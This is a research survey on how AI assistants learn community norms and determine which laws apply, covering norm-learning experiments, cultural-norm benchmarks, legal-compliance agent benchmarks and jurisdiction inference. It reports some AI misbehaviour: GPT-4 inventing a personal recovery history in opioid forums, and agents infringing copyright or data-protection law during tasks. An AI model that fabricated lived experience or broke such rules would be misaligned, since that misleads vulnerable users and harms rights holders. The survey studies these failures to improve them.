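The assistant also can't tell from the silence which rule the nurse broke. Suppose that on the same day she skipped the morning greeting and sat in the senior nurse's chair. If the assistant thinks there might be a norm against each of the three acts, her colleagues' silence raises the odds of all three norms by the same factor. Cranefield and colleagues assume that sanctions are ambiguous in this way, because they consider it unrealistic for a learner to match each sanction to a norm. To tell the three possible norms apart, the assistant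 needs to see somebody break one rule while keeping the others, or to ask.

### Why communities keep silly rules

The rules about greetings and chairs may be silly rules, which look pointless but can help a community hold together. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, each buyer joins a boycott only if she expects the other to join. Serious wrongs may be rare, so members get few chances to see whether the others would still help to punish one. Greetings happen every morning, and if colleagues still frown at a nurse who skips one, she has some reason to think they would also act against someone who mistreated a patient.

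Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield modelled this effect in *Legible Normativity* and found that agents in groups with many silly rules judged faster and more accurately whether the group enforced its important ones. The version for AI researchers, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), proves that groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs if the rules impose no burden, and uses simulations for rules that are burdensome to follow and enforce. According to *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), those simulations showed that groups with silly rules maintained their population better after a shock to members' belief in enforcement, provided the burden of the rules was low enough. Hadfield adds, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, that such groups also notice sooner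 when the pattern of enforcement changes.

This evidence comes from models. A pointless rule can also persist without helping anybody. In another of Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, three agents that started without norms converged on a shared set of norms, many of them silly. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the agents' built-in dislike of breaking norms, which can equally stabilise harmful norms.

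Silly rules are hard for an AI system to guess, whatever keeps them in place, because it can't derive them from a purpose. An assistant that told nurses to skip the greeting because it wastes time could also weaken a signal that the ward relies on.

### A debate community that refuses to answer

Wynn and colleagues tested language models with silly rules because models are unlikely to know them from training data. In their debate community, two agents running GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, discuss difficult multiple-choice questions and obey a hidden norm about how to write. A newcomer running Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, joins them. It answers more accurately when it can read the others' reasoning, but they share their reasoning only if its latest message obeyed the norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." Each run covers 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion per question.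 The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the run continues.

Wynn and colleagues adapted 38 of the 48 norms from a test of how well models follow instructions, such as including a check mark or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other 10 involve invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and".

A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates almost never followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. The same design also failed with Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model from Anthropic. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

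- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to resemble transcripts of the other agents, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first summarises the rule in a sentence or two, using only compliant examples, and then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares messages that obeyed the norm with messages that met a refusal.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of its own best guess, and of what each of the other agents seems to believe and enforce.

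The modules helped a great deal, but unevenly. Direct Edit, which never states a rule, was the strongest, and its messages followed the norm 61% of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63% on Gemma 4 31B, a larger Google model, but only 12% on GPT-5 nano and 6% on Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Across all modules, the success rate was 61% for norms that required one small insertion and 17% for norms that required an exact count. Results could also differ widely between norms of the same form. With Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B, the newcomer began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was the norm.

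Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs an explicit component for reasoning about norms, but their prompts make that hard to establish. In three of the four modules, they tell the model that a hidden convention exists, and in two of those they also suggest looking at symbols, wording and formatting. They don't mention a norm to the memory-only newcomer and only encourage it to restart the conversation if others won't engage. Some of the gain may therefore come from these hints. A low score can also mean that a model found the norm but couldn't follow it, which is likely when the norm requires an exact count.

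### Copying habits along with the norm

To test whether newcomers could tell a norm from a habit, Wynn and colleagues gave individual community members quirks that nobody enforced. One agent might write entirely in lower case, while the norm required a smiley face. The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one run the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the module's description of it also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. The two modules designed to attend to sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied quirks somewhat less but still copied them.

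Psychologists call this copying of pointless actions over-imitation. Children do it too, often because they mistake a pointless action for a norm, but Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that they copy less when copying has drawbacks. To test whether models would also copy less, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following still fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the long-winded habits and kept following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models, both measures fell by more than half.

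The transcripts probably contained enough information to avoid this. If one agent uses a star and the other never does, every message from the second agent breaks the supposed norm "use a star" without drawing a refusal. In the worked example, each such message would cut the odds of that norm to a tenth or less. The refusals the newcomer received were less informative. An ordinary message breaks most of the 48 norms at once, so a refusal rules out only the few that the message satisfied.

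These results come from one small newcomer model, one kind of exam question, and norms about the surface features of a text. The community is also unusually simple, because its norm is already settled, its members always comply, and every breach by the newcomer brings an immediate refusal. The newcomer never has to keep two communities' norms apart.

### Larger models in a different test

Li and colleagues tested larger models in NormGym, where the model under test controlled the newcomer. The newcomer moved around a simulated café for 200 steps among agents that followed one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving only by the left door. A red cross marked anyone who broke the norm. A later trial counted as a success if the newcomer finished its task without breaking the norm. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro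 in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not discovering the norm. On half of the norms, the best human result for each norm averaged 88.0%. This shows that people can solve the task, but not how well a typical person would do.

NormGym also reports a more favourable result on copying. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which both banned using a particular door, and in one of these it mistook the pauses for a custom of queueing and giving way. A capable model doesn't necessarily copy everything it sees, although this test was easier because it used norms the model had already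 mastered.

The larger models had a different weakness. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this rule without a penalty, but revised its belief only when it was penalised itself. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the idea after a few such moves. Human participants mostly reported learning from others' behaviour or from both that and their own mistakes.

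Like the Bayesian newcomer, the models also tended to invent norms. In Claude Opus 5's final descriptions, 43% of the rules were neither part of the real norm nor implied by it. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others from the same family, its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still took almost no account of what other agents did.

NormGym's sanctions are public, immediate and unmistakable, and its norms never change. On a ward, the evidence is weaker and mistakes have real consequences. An assistant that learns mainly from its own violations would discover the custom about swaps only after giving bad advice, and colleagues would stop helping the nurse who followed it.

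## What language models know about norms in different communities

The newcomers in the debate community and NormGym had to discover norms that their training data didn't contain. A language model starts with some knowledge of everyday norms, though, because people have written a great deal about table manners, dress and religious holidays. If that knowledge were reliable, the nurse's assistant would have less to learn on the ward. Researchers have tested how accurate this knowledge is across societies, and whether models act on it when they do a job.

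### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024, in their local languages. It combined 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing and flirting, with 10 situations, such as a party or a public park, to make 150 scenarios. Participants rated how appropriate each scenario was, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate each society's average rating for every scenario. They then repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

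A model's estimates can be wrong about how much societies differ or about which societies are stricter. Suppose three societies rate arguing in a restaurant at −1, 0 and 1. Estimates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 have the right order but half the spread, while estimates of 1, 0 and −1 have the right spread but the reverse order. Eriksson and colleagues measured spread by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates by that of the survey averages, and order by the correlation between the estimates and the averages.

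| Model | Spread relative to survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios, within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models did well in the last column, but a model could do so without knowing anything about particular societies. Some behaviour is frowned on nearly everywhere, so a model that gave all 90 societies the same ratings would still match each one fairly well. The first two columns test whether a model knows how societies differ, and all four models did poorly on them.

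The narrow spread may not be a separate fault, because a forecaster who knows little about how societies differ should keep estimates close to the average. If estimates correlate with the truth at *r*, their squared error is smallest when their spread is *r* times the true spread. With a correlation of about 0.3, a spread of nearly half the true one is, if anything, too wide. Judging by GPT-5's average scores, stretching its estimates to the full surveyed spread would raise their squared error by roughly half. The more serious weakness is therefore that the models often fail to identify which societies are stricter.

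The models were much more accurate about some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did best on behaviour that survey participants thought critics would call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviour. If so, models will be least accurate about norms that members rarely discuss, which probably include a ward's custom about swapping shifts.

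Errors were also smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between development and error of −0.52 to −0.77 across the four models. Most of this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its survey ratings varied from one scenario to another. The errors may therefore be smaller because these societies' ratings are easier to predict, rather than because the models have learned more about them.

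When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their own ratings for the United States in three cases, and for Australia in the fourth, with the United States second. However, they didn't match Americans' actual answers especially well. An assistant that isn't told where its user lives may fall back on an inaccurate picture of American norms.

In the average society surveyed, about 70% of participants were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. Asking GPT-5 about students barely improved its match with student answers, so the choice of participants probably doesn't explain the poor results. The way the researchers ran the models may have mattered more. They asked for only a number, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had the two lowest correlations, answered without reasoning first. All four models now have successors.

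### NormAd and the meaning of "neutral"

An older and widely used test asks for a verdict instead of a rating. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and had GPT-4 Turbo turn them into about 2,600 short stories. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party. The model has to say whether that was acceptable, and can answer "yes", "no" or "neither". The test supplies one of three kinds of context:

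- **The rule:** guests should leave a little food to show appreciation.
- **The country and a value:** Egypt, and respect for the host's effort.
- **The country alone:** Egypt.

The right answer in Michael's case is "no". The best of the original models scored 51–56% when given only the country. GPT-4 scored 87.6% when given the rule, and two graduate students scored 95.6%. Rao and colleagues concluded that models adapt poorly to different cultures, do better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones, and approve of conduct too readily.

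Those conclusions depend partly on the stories whose correct answer is "neither", which the benchmark labels "neutral". Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, point out that this label means the supplied rule has nothing to do with the story, not that people find the conduct neither good nor bad. In one example, the rule is about dressing neatly, but the story is about a guest who greets and thanks her host. A model can notice this mismatch if it is given the rule, but not if it is given only the word "Peru". If it then sensibly answers that thanking a host is acceptable, the benchmark marks it wrong.

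About 30% of the stories are neutral, so a model that never answered "neither" could score at most 69.5%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% when given only the country, because it got every neutral story wrong and about 94% of the others right.

Singh and colleagues then split the test in two, asking seven models whether the norm applies to the story and, separately, whether the conduct follows it. They scored each question on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they gave the models only the country instead of the rule, the average score for whether a norm applies fell from 0.63 to 0.05. The score for whether the conduct follows it fell from 0.88 to 0.53, still well above chance.

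Several of the original conclusions still hold in a narrower form. Supplying the rule helps models judge conduct, as the rise from 0.53 to 0.88 shows. Most models still approve of conduct too readily. When given only the country, they recognised on average 86% of acceptable conduct but only 66% of unacceptable conduct, although Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 96% and 91% respectively.

The overall scores include questions that the prompt makes almost unanswerable, so low scores are not good evidence that models lack cultural knowledge. The models' failures on neutral stories are also weak evidence of overconfidence, because the two strongest models got about 87% of these stories right when they could see the rule and the prompt explained what "neither" meant. The gap between English-speaking and African-Islamic countries needs a new test, since the original comparison used scores that mix the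 two questions. There is no human score for people who saw only the country. The often-quoted figure of about 92% comes from people who also saw the value, and it covers 36 stories from India, China and South Korea.

The same caution applies to work that builds on NormAd. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), seven small models scored 43–51% without the rule and 64–71% with it. Part of that gain must come from the neutral stories, which become answerable once the rule is given. Pairs of models improved further by debating each story, and one pair reached 79.7%. Every debate included the rule, so this further improvement is in applying a supplied norm rather than in knowing what Egyptians or Peruvians expect.

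Five of the small models in the audit were also more likely to say that a rule didn't apply when the conduct broke it, by 38 percentage points on average, even when they were shown the rule. The two strongest models showed no such gap. A small model that makes this mistake on a ward could tell the nurse that the roster policy doesn't cover her case when she is about to breach it.

### Norms between people and norms for an assistant

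NormAd's stories concern how people treat one another, but an assistant can also offend the person it is talking to. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, classify norms along six dimensions:

- the culture in which the norm exists
- the situation it covers
- whether it governs dealings between people, between a person and an AI, or both
- whether it concerns behaviour, belief or language
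- whether its wording commands or describes
- whether law or informal pressure enforces it.

Norms between people can be separated from norms for conversations with AI, because an assistant breaks them in different ways. An assistant can't itself break the Egyptian norm of leaving some food on the plate, but it can wrongly tell a visitor to Egypt to finish everything. It can directly break a Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited. People may also expect more deference from an AI than from another person, so following the same norm can mean different behavior for each.

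Cheng and colleagues tested the scheme on NormAd's norms. For each norm they generated 40 prompts, half of which named the country. One language model selected the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the answer violated them. The table gives the percentage of answers that violated a norm.

| Model | Between people, country unnamed | Between people, country named | With the AI, country unnamed | With the AI, country named |
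|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22 | 16 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Naming the country helped Gemini follow interpersonal norms, made no difference to GPT-4o and coincided with more violations by Claude. So a model may not give better advice once it knows where the user is. All three models violated fewer norms of Western countries, such as the United States and Sweden, than of China or South Korea.

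These percentages don't measure how often models offend people in ordinary use. Some of the prompts press the model to break a norm, and Cheng and colleagues did not check the automated verdicts with human experts. They acknowledge that existing collections contain few norms written for conversations with AI. When the user names no country, it is debatable whether an answer that ignores one country's etiquette violates a norm.

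### Norms in opioid-recovery forums

Communities much smaller than a country have norms too. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, studied five Reddit forums where people recovering from opioid use support one another. To identify norms, they sorted the forums' relevant published rules into six groups, such as respecting anonymity and not telling people what dose to take. They also compared the most and least popular replies to 50 posts to find unwritten expectations, and added norms from 61 research articles on online health communities.

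The researchers had GPT-4, by then an old model, reply to 17,341 posts from people seeking support. A second language model assessed the replies, and the researchers checked a small sample of its assessments against human judgements.

| Norm | Source | Replies that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't promote clinics or products | Written rule | 99% |
| Respect anonymity | Written rule and research | 94% |
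| Don't prescribe doses or treatment | Written rule and popular replies | 65% |
| Use the community's own terms | Popular replies and research | 80% |
| Share lived experience | Popular replies and research | 30% |
| Cite sources | Popular replies and research | 5% |

GPT-4 didn't always follow norms that had been written down. The rule against prescribing is among the most important for safety, yet GPT-4 broke it in about a third of its replies, sometimes by recommending a schedule for reducing a dose. The rules it nearly always followed ban things a chatbot has little reason to do, such as advertising a clinic.

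Following a norm could also do harm. Members value replies from people who have been through recovery themselves, and GPT-4 sometimes followed this norm by inventing a past, as in "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself" ("subs" being Suboxone, a medication for opioid dependence). A reader may trust such a reply because it appears to come from experience. The norm is meant for human speakers, so the addressee field in a record of it should specify humans. Applying Cheng and colleagues' distinction between norms for people and norms for AI would also reveal the problem.

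Members' vocabulary caused a similar problem. People in recovery may jokingly call each other "addicts", but forum members are also expected to combat stigma, and the clinical experts on the team thought the word could stigmatise readers when it came from an AI. A test that only measured whether replies sounded like the community would have given GPT-4 a higher score for using it.

### Country as a stand-in for community

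Most of these tests identify a community by its country, which Cheng and colleagues call a practical proxy. It is convenient because surveys and reference works are organised by country and a user's country is often easy to establish. Country may be close to the right unit for state law, but it is much cruder for customs.

One difficulty is that norms vary within a country. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas describes only each country's dominant culture and leaves out variation between regions and social classes. *Can I Introduce My Boyfriend to My Grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 1,699 Iranian norms that records the setting and demographic features that go with each one. As the title suggests, these details are needed because whether a behavior is acceptable may depend on the people involved as much as on the country.

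The everyday-norms survey roughly measures how far individuals depart from their society's average. Eriksson and colleagues compared each participant's distance from the average with the model's. In the typical society, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to the average than 82% of participants were, and GPT-5.4's were closer than 46%. These results are respectable for the models, but they also show that many people disagree with the average of their own society. A model that estimated that average perfectly could still misjudge the person it was talking to.

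Diasporas are also hard to represent by country. An Egyptian family in Munich may keep the custom of leaving a little food at dinner, drop it, or observe it only when grandparents visit. NormAd attaches each story to one country, so it can't test whether a model handles such a family well. A model given the label "Germany" would probably miss the custom, while one given "Egypt" could wrongly assume that a daughter who grew up in Munich keeps it.

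Broader groupings don't solve this. Survey respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the four models recovered these differences, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Across 16 societies, prompting in the local language made the models' estimates differ more between societies and raised their correlation with the survey by 0.04 to 0.12. But in a closer test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the extra differences matched the real ones better for only two of the four models.

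The models usually made societies look too similar, but in 7% to 17% of scenarios, depending on the model, they exaggerated the differences, which is a form of stereotyping. Rao and colleagues warn that treating culture as fixed can reinforce stereotypes, and that users may see heavy adaptation as mimicry or manipulation. They recommend that models adapt to norms and values that users supply, and that users be able to opt out. Following this advice, a model would ask the nurse which holiday she observes instead of guessing from her name or accent.

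### Acting on a norm

A model may correctly judge a story about a norm and then break that norm while working. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this under European Union law in *EU-Agent-Bench*. They gave models a job, software tools and an ordinary request that did not ask for anything illegal. In one case, an agent at a car insurer has to summarise a dashcam video, including relevant sounds. The audio tool has a setting that detects voices, and the benchmark counts switching it on as a breach of EU data protection law.

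The benchmark has 600 requests in six areas, including copyright, competition and discrimination. The seven models tested followed the law in 38% to 55% of runs, with Qwen3 14B the lowest and Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest. Adding the relevant legal text to Gemini's instructions and telling it to comply made almost no difference.

These figures probably overstate how often agents would break the law. Data protection law permits some processing for a legitimate interest or to fulfil a contract, as Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge, but the marking scheme for the dashcam task doesn't account for these exceptions. The agent in that scenario is also instructed to be as comprehensive as it can and to use its tools without asking permission, which pushes it towards switching everything on. The researchers also discarded any run in which the agent didn't use the required tool, so an agent that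 held back out of caution would have earned no credit for it.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) is a cleaner test under US law. An agent must choose a picture for a website, a T-shirt or an investor presentation. Half of the 200 pictures are free to use and half are under copyright. They look alike, but each file has a copyright notice that the agent can open. The researchers tested 11 models and 176 people without legal training, and varied the request. The table gives the percentage of choices that infringed copyright, averaged across the three tasks.

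| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told not to worry about it, and to hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38 | 11 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 13 | 26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50 | 25 | 66 |

When nobody mentioned copyright law, Llama 4 Scout did no better than an agent picking at random, which would break copyright half the time. Reminding the agents of the law gave them no information about which pictures were protected, but it still cut violations by half or more. Much of the initial failure therefore came from not checking.

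Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations by three of the models. In about 45%, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In another 25%, it read the notice but then lost track of it, or assumed the user already had permission because the file was in the project folder. In about 10%, it recognised the risk but put the user's wishes first.

When told not to worry about licences, all seven proprietary models infringed copyright less often than when the request didn't mention licences, possibly because the word "licences" served as a reminder. The four models with downloadable weights infringed it more often, as people did.

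It is unclear why a short reminder worked here when the full text of the law barely helped in EU-Agent-Bench. In the copyright task, the agent can look up a plain label, while the insurer's agent has to work out which settings are unlawful and has been told to be thorough. Both benchmarks also judge only a small part of an agent's work. Two other benchmarks go further. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) checks compliance across the whole record of an agent's actions, and *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) sets 240 tasks in which the request does not state the regulatory duty.

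To find out whether its assistant respects the roster policy, a hospital would have to give it ordinary requests in the rostering software, most of which don't mention the policy, and check whether it looks the policy up before approving a shift swap. The hospital would learn little from quizzing the assistant about the policy.

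## Identifying which community or jurisdiction a request falls under

An assistant has to know whose rule applies before it can look the rule up. The nurse asks in English about a religious holiday, without naming a country, employer or faith. The hospital could give its own assistant some of these facts in advance. An assistant open to the public has to infer them from the conversation and the user's data, or ask.

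### The user, the deployer and other people affected

Suppose the nurse also asks the assistant to send a patient's records to a clinic in Switzerland, where the patient is moving. Her own communities include the ward and perhaps a church. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the assistant into use, and its policy determines which records staff may send this way. The patient and the Swiss clinic are third parties. German law protects the patient's confidentiality regardless of what the nurse and the hospital prefer, and Swiss law may govern what the clinic does with the records.

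A system that stored one jurisdiction for the whole conversation would record "Germany" and miss the Swiss rules. It needs a separate entry for each party. Mistakes about third parties are also harder to catch. If the assistant gets the nurse's country wrong, she may notice and correct it, but the patient can't correct a mistake because they never see the conversation.

### What each signal shows

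*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to make AI systems follow the law. It suggests that a system could determine the jurisdiction from geolocation, information about the user or deployer, and agreements that name a jurisdiction. The table adds the user's statements, language, the forum where the output will appear, and the people it will affect. The table's entries on errors and privacy are judgements rather than measurements.

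| Signal | What it shows | How it misleads | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated location | Where the user says she is | She may mean her home, not her workplace, or lie to get a more permissive answer | Low, since she chooses what to reveal |
| Geolocation | Where the device appears to be | Travel, commuting across a border, software that disguises location | Moderate for a rough location, high for continuous tracking |
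| Account data | Billing country, employer, past conversations | Goes out of date when she moves or changes jobs | High if the system builds a profile from it |
| Deployer | Whose workplace rules apply | A deployer may have staff in several countries | Low |
| Contract terms | Which law the parties chose | Covers only that agreement and doesn't bind outsiders | Low for standard terms, higher for her employment contract |
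| Language | What she can read and write | Many countries share a language, and migrants keep theirs | Low, though it may hint at her origin |
| Forum for the output | Whose posting rules and customs apply | Readers may copy the text elsewhere | High if membership is sensitive, as in an opioid-recovery forum |
| People affected | Whose rights the output could breach | The user may not know where they live | High, because they haven't agreed to share anything |

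Most of these signals indicate location, so they help more with identifying which state's law applies than which communities a person has joined. Knowing that a device is in Munich doesn't reveal the nurse's faith. Her past conversations might, but they are among the most sensitive data the assistant holds, so it is better to ask her.

Two signals may agree only because one comes from the other. For example, a provider might fill in an account's country from the device's location at sign-up, and a match between the two would then add no evidence of the request's jurisdiction.

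The deployer's identity reveals a lot about which community or jurisdiction a request falls under, with very little loss of privacy. A hospital can state its location and current policies in the assistant's system prompt without using any data about the nurse who asks a question. But the assistant could still answer incorrectly if she lived in Austria, commuted to work in Germany and asked about her income tax.

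### An audit of language as a signal

A model with no other evidence of a request's community or jurisdiction may infer it from the language of the request. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested whether models do this. They wrote 60 short prompts, each in English and Chinese, on legal and administrative subjects such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". The prompts named no country, statute or agency.

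Seven models answered the prompts, four from US developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese developers (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Chat). The researchers ran every prompt without adding a system prompt, with a system prompt asking for direct and concise help, and with one demanding a single best answer. This produced 2,520 answers.

A bilingual annotator labelled each answer with the country whose framework it mainly used, without seeing which model had written it. The annotator used "multiple" for answers that covered several countries without choosing one, and "generic" for answers that gave only general principles. A second annotator relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them. The table gives percentages of answers, pooled across the seven models.

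| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another country | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None added | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Concise help | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
| Concise help | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
| One answer only | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

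When the models had to give one answer, they used a US framework for 74.5% of English inputs and a Chinese framework for 53.3% of Chinese inputs. When they didn't have to, the figure for English fell to about a quarter, because most answers compared countries or stayed general, but the figure for Chinese hardly changed. A Chinese speaker in Germany therefore risks getting China's rules in ordinary use, while an English speaker there runs the greatest risk of getting US rules when the deployer requires a single answer.

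All seven models leaned towards the US in English and towards China in Chinese under every system prompt. The developer's home country didn't explain this pattern. When told to give one answer in English, the Chinese-developed models used a US framework for 81% of inputs and the US-developed models for 70%. The strength of the lean varied by model. Across the three system prompts, GPT-5.4 used a US framework for 25% of English inputs and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%.

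The prompts had no correct country, so the audit measures how often models assume one, not how often they are wrong. Most people who write in Chinese live in China, so the assumption may often be right. The prompts also used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the guess is more reasonable. The people at risk are migrants, foreign students and others who need the rules of a country whose language they don't prefer. Wang and Suresh didn't measure how often these people receive the wrong country's rules, or whether they notice.

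The prompts were also bare phrases, whereas real questions usually contain more clues and conversations allow follow-ups. Wang and Suresh can't separate the effect of language from the effects of translation wording or hidden instructions that providers may add. They tested only two languages, and one person labelled the full set.

### Defaults in other languages and in real queries

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as the emergency phone number and the legal drinking age. In languages other than English, about half of the responses included the US answer, although it matched a local answer only 26% of the time. Most often, the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the US one (17.5% of responses). In another 6.5%, the US answer replaced the local one. For example,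 a model asked in French when the constitution was signed gave the date of the US Constitution.

This is compatible with the near absence of US frameworks from the audit's Chinese answers, because Wang and Suresh labelled each answer by its main framework, while Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every US answer that a model offered as valid.

Languages shared by several countries create a further problem. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. Within a language, the models favoured places with more speakers, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras and Bolivia in Spanish. Training models to follow instructions reduced this imbalance because they then listed more answers, but it also made them mention the US more.

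Naming the place removes the ambiguity but not every error. Among models that answered more than 70% of questions correctly with the place named, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their mistakes. A hospital that names Germany in its system prompt should still test whether the answers follow US rules.

The problem also appears in queries that people typed for their own purposes. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann et al., 2026) gave three current models such queries in English and found that about 9% of answers assumed a US setting when nothing in the query indicated one. Many of these queries, such as a request for foods high in protein, don't depend on a jurisdiction, which probably explains much of the gap between this figure and the audit's. Web search didn't help overall. The rate with search was about 13%, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved significantly. A search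 engine without information about the user's country can also return pages for the wrong one.

### Proposals for determining jurisdiction

Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law an AI system might follow: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people affected by its actions are. They note that the nature of the decision matters, and they don't choose one place for all purposes. In the nurse's case, the developer is in the US, the servers could be in Ireland and the hospital is in Germany. The servers' location has little to do with whether she may refuse a shift, and the provider could move them without changing her rights. The location of affected people matters more when she sends the patient's records to Switzerland.

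Kolt and colleagues propose regularly updated collections of legal knowledge for each jurisdiction, which a system could consult as it answers. Developers and deployers could also put rules for determining jurisdiction into system prompts and the surrounding software. The survey calls for tests of how accurately systems determine jurisdiction, and for more openness about design decisions such as the choice of jurisdiction. Wang and Suresh's audit can't test this accuracy because it has no right answers. A better test would give the system a case whose jurisdiction is known but whose signals conflict, such as an Austrian address, a German employer and a message in Turkish.

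Kolt and colleagues also ask who may determine the jurisdiction. They name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates but leave the question open. The question is difficult partly because it combines a fact with a rule. The nurse and the hospital know best where she works, but a rule is needed to settle whether her workplace, her home or her employer's headquarters determines which law governs her leave. Legislators and courts already make such rules using connecting factors, the facts that link a case to a legal order.

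This suggests that users and deployers should be able to supply the facts but not choose the rule. Otherwise, a user might name the most permissive country, and a developer might name the one where it faces the least liability. Developers still have some power in unclear cases, because a model that silently defaults to US law in effect sets the jurisdiction, even if nobody at the company intended it.

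The proposals cover law, but no legislature decides whether a ward's customs or a faith's norms apply to the nurse. For those, the assistant has to rely mainly on what she and the other members of each community say.

### When to ask

A simple rule can guide the decision to ask. As an illustration, let *p* be the chance that the assistant has the wrong jurisdiction, *L* the cost of answering for the wrong one, and *c* the cost of a question, including the user's time and any loss of privacy. The assistant should ask when

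*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the assistant is 75% confident that the nurse works in Germany, and that a wrong answer counts as a loss of 20 and a clarifying question as a loss of 2. The expected loss from answering is 0.25 × 20 = 5, which exceeds 2, so the assistant should ask. At 90% confidence, the two losses are equal. If a wrong answer counted as a loss of only 4, the expected loss at 75% confidence would be 1, and the assistant should answer.

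This rule assumes that the user's reply removes all risk of error. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version. They compare the expected value of the best action after a reply with the value of the best action now:

net value of asking = *V*(after the reply) − *V*(now) − *c*.

The assistant asks its best question if that question's net value is positive. *CATWAY* (2026), on robots that receive ambiguous instructions, derives the same condition for a single question. In the nurse's case, a vague reply might reduce the chance of error only from 25% to 18%. The question would then reduce the expected loss by 0.07 × 20 = 1.4, less than the penalty of 2 for asking it.

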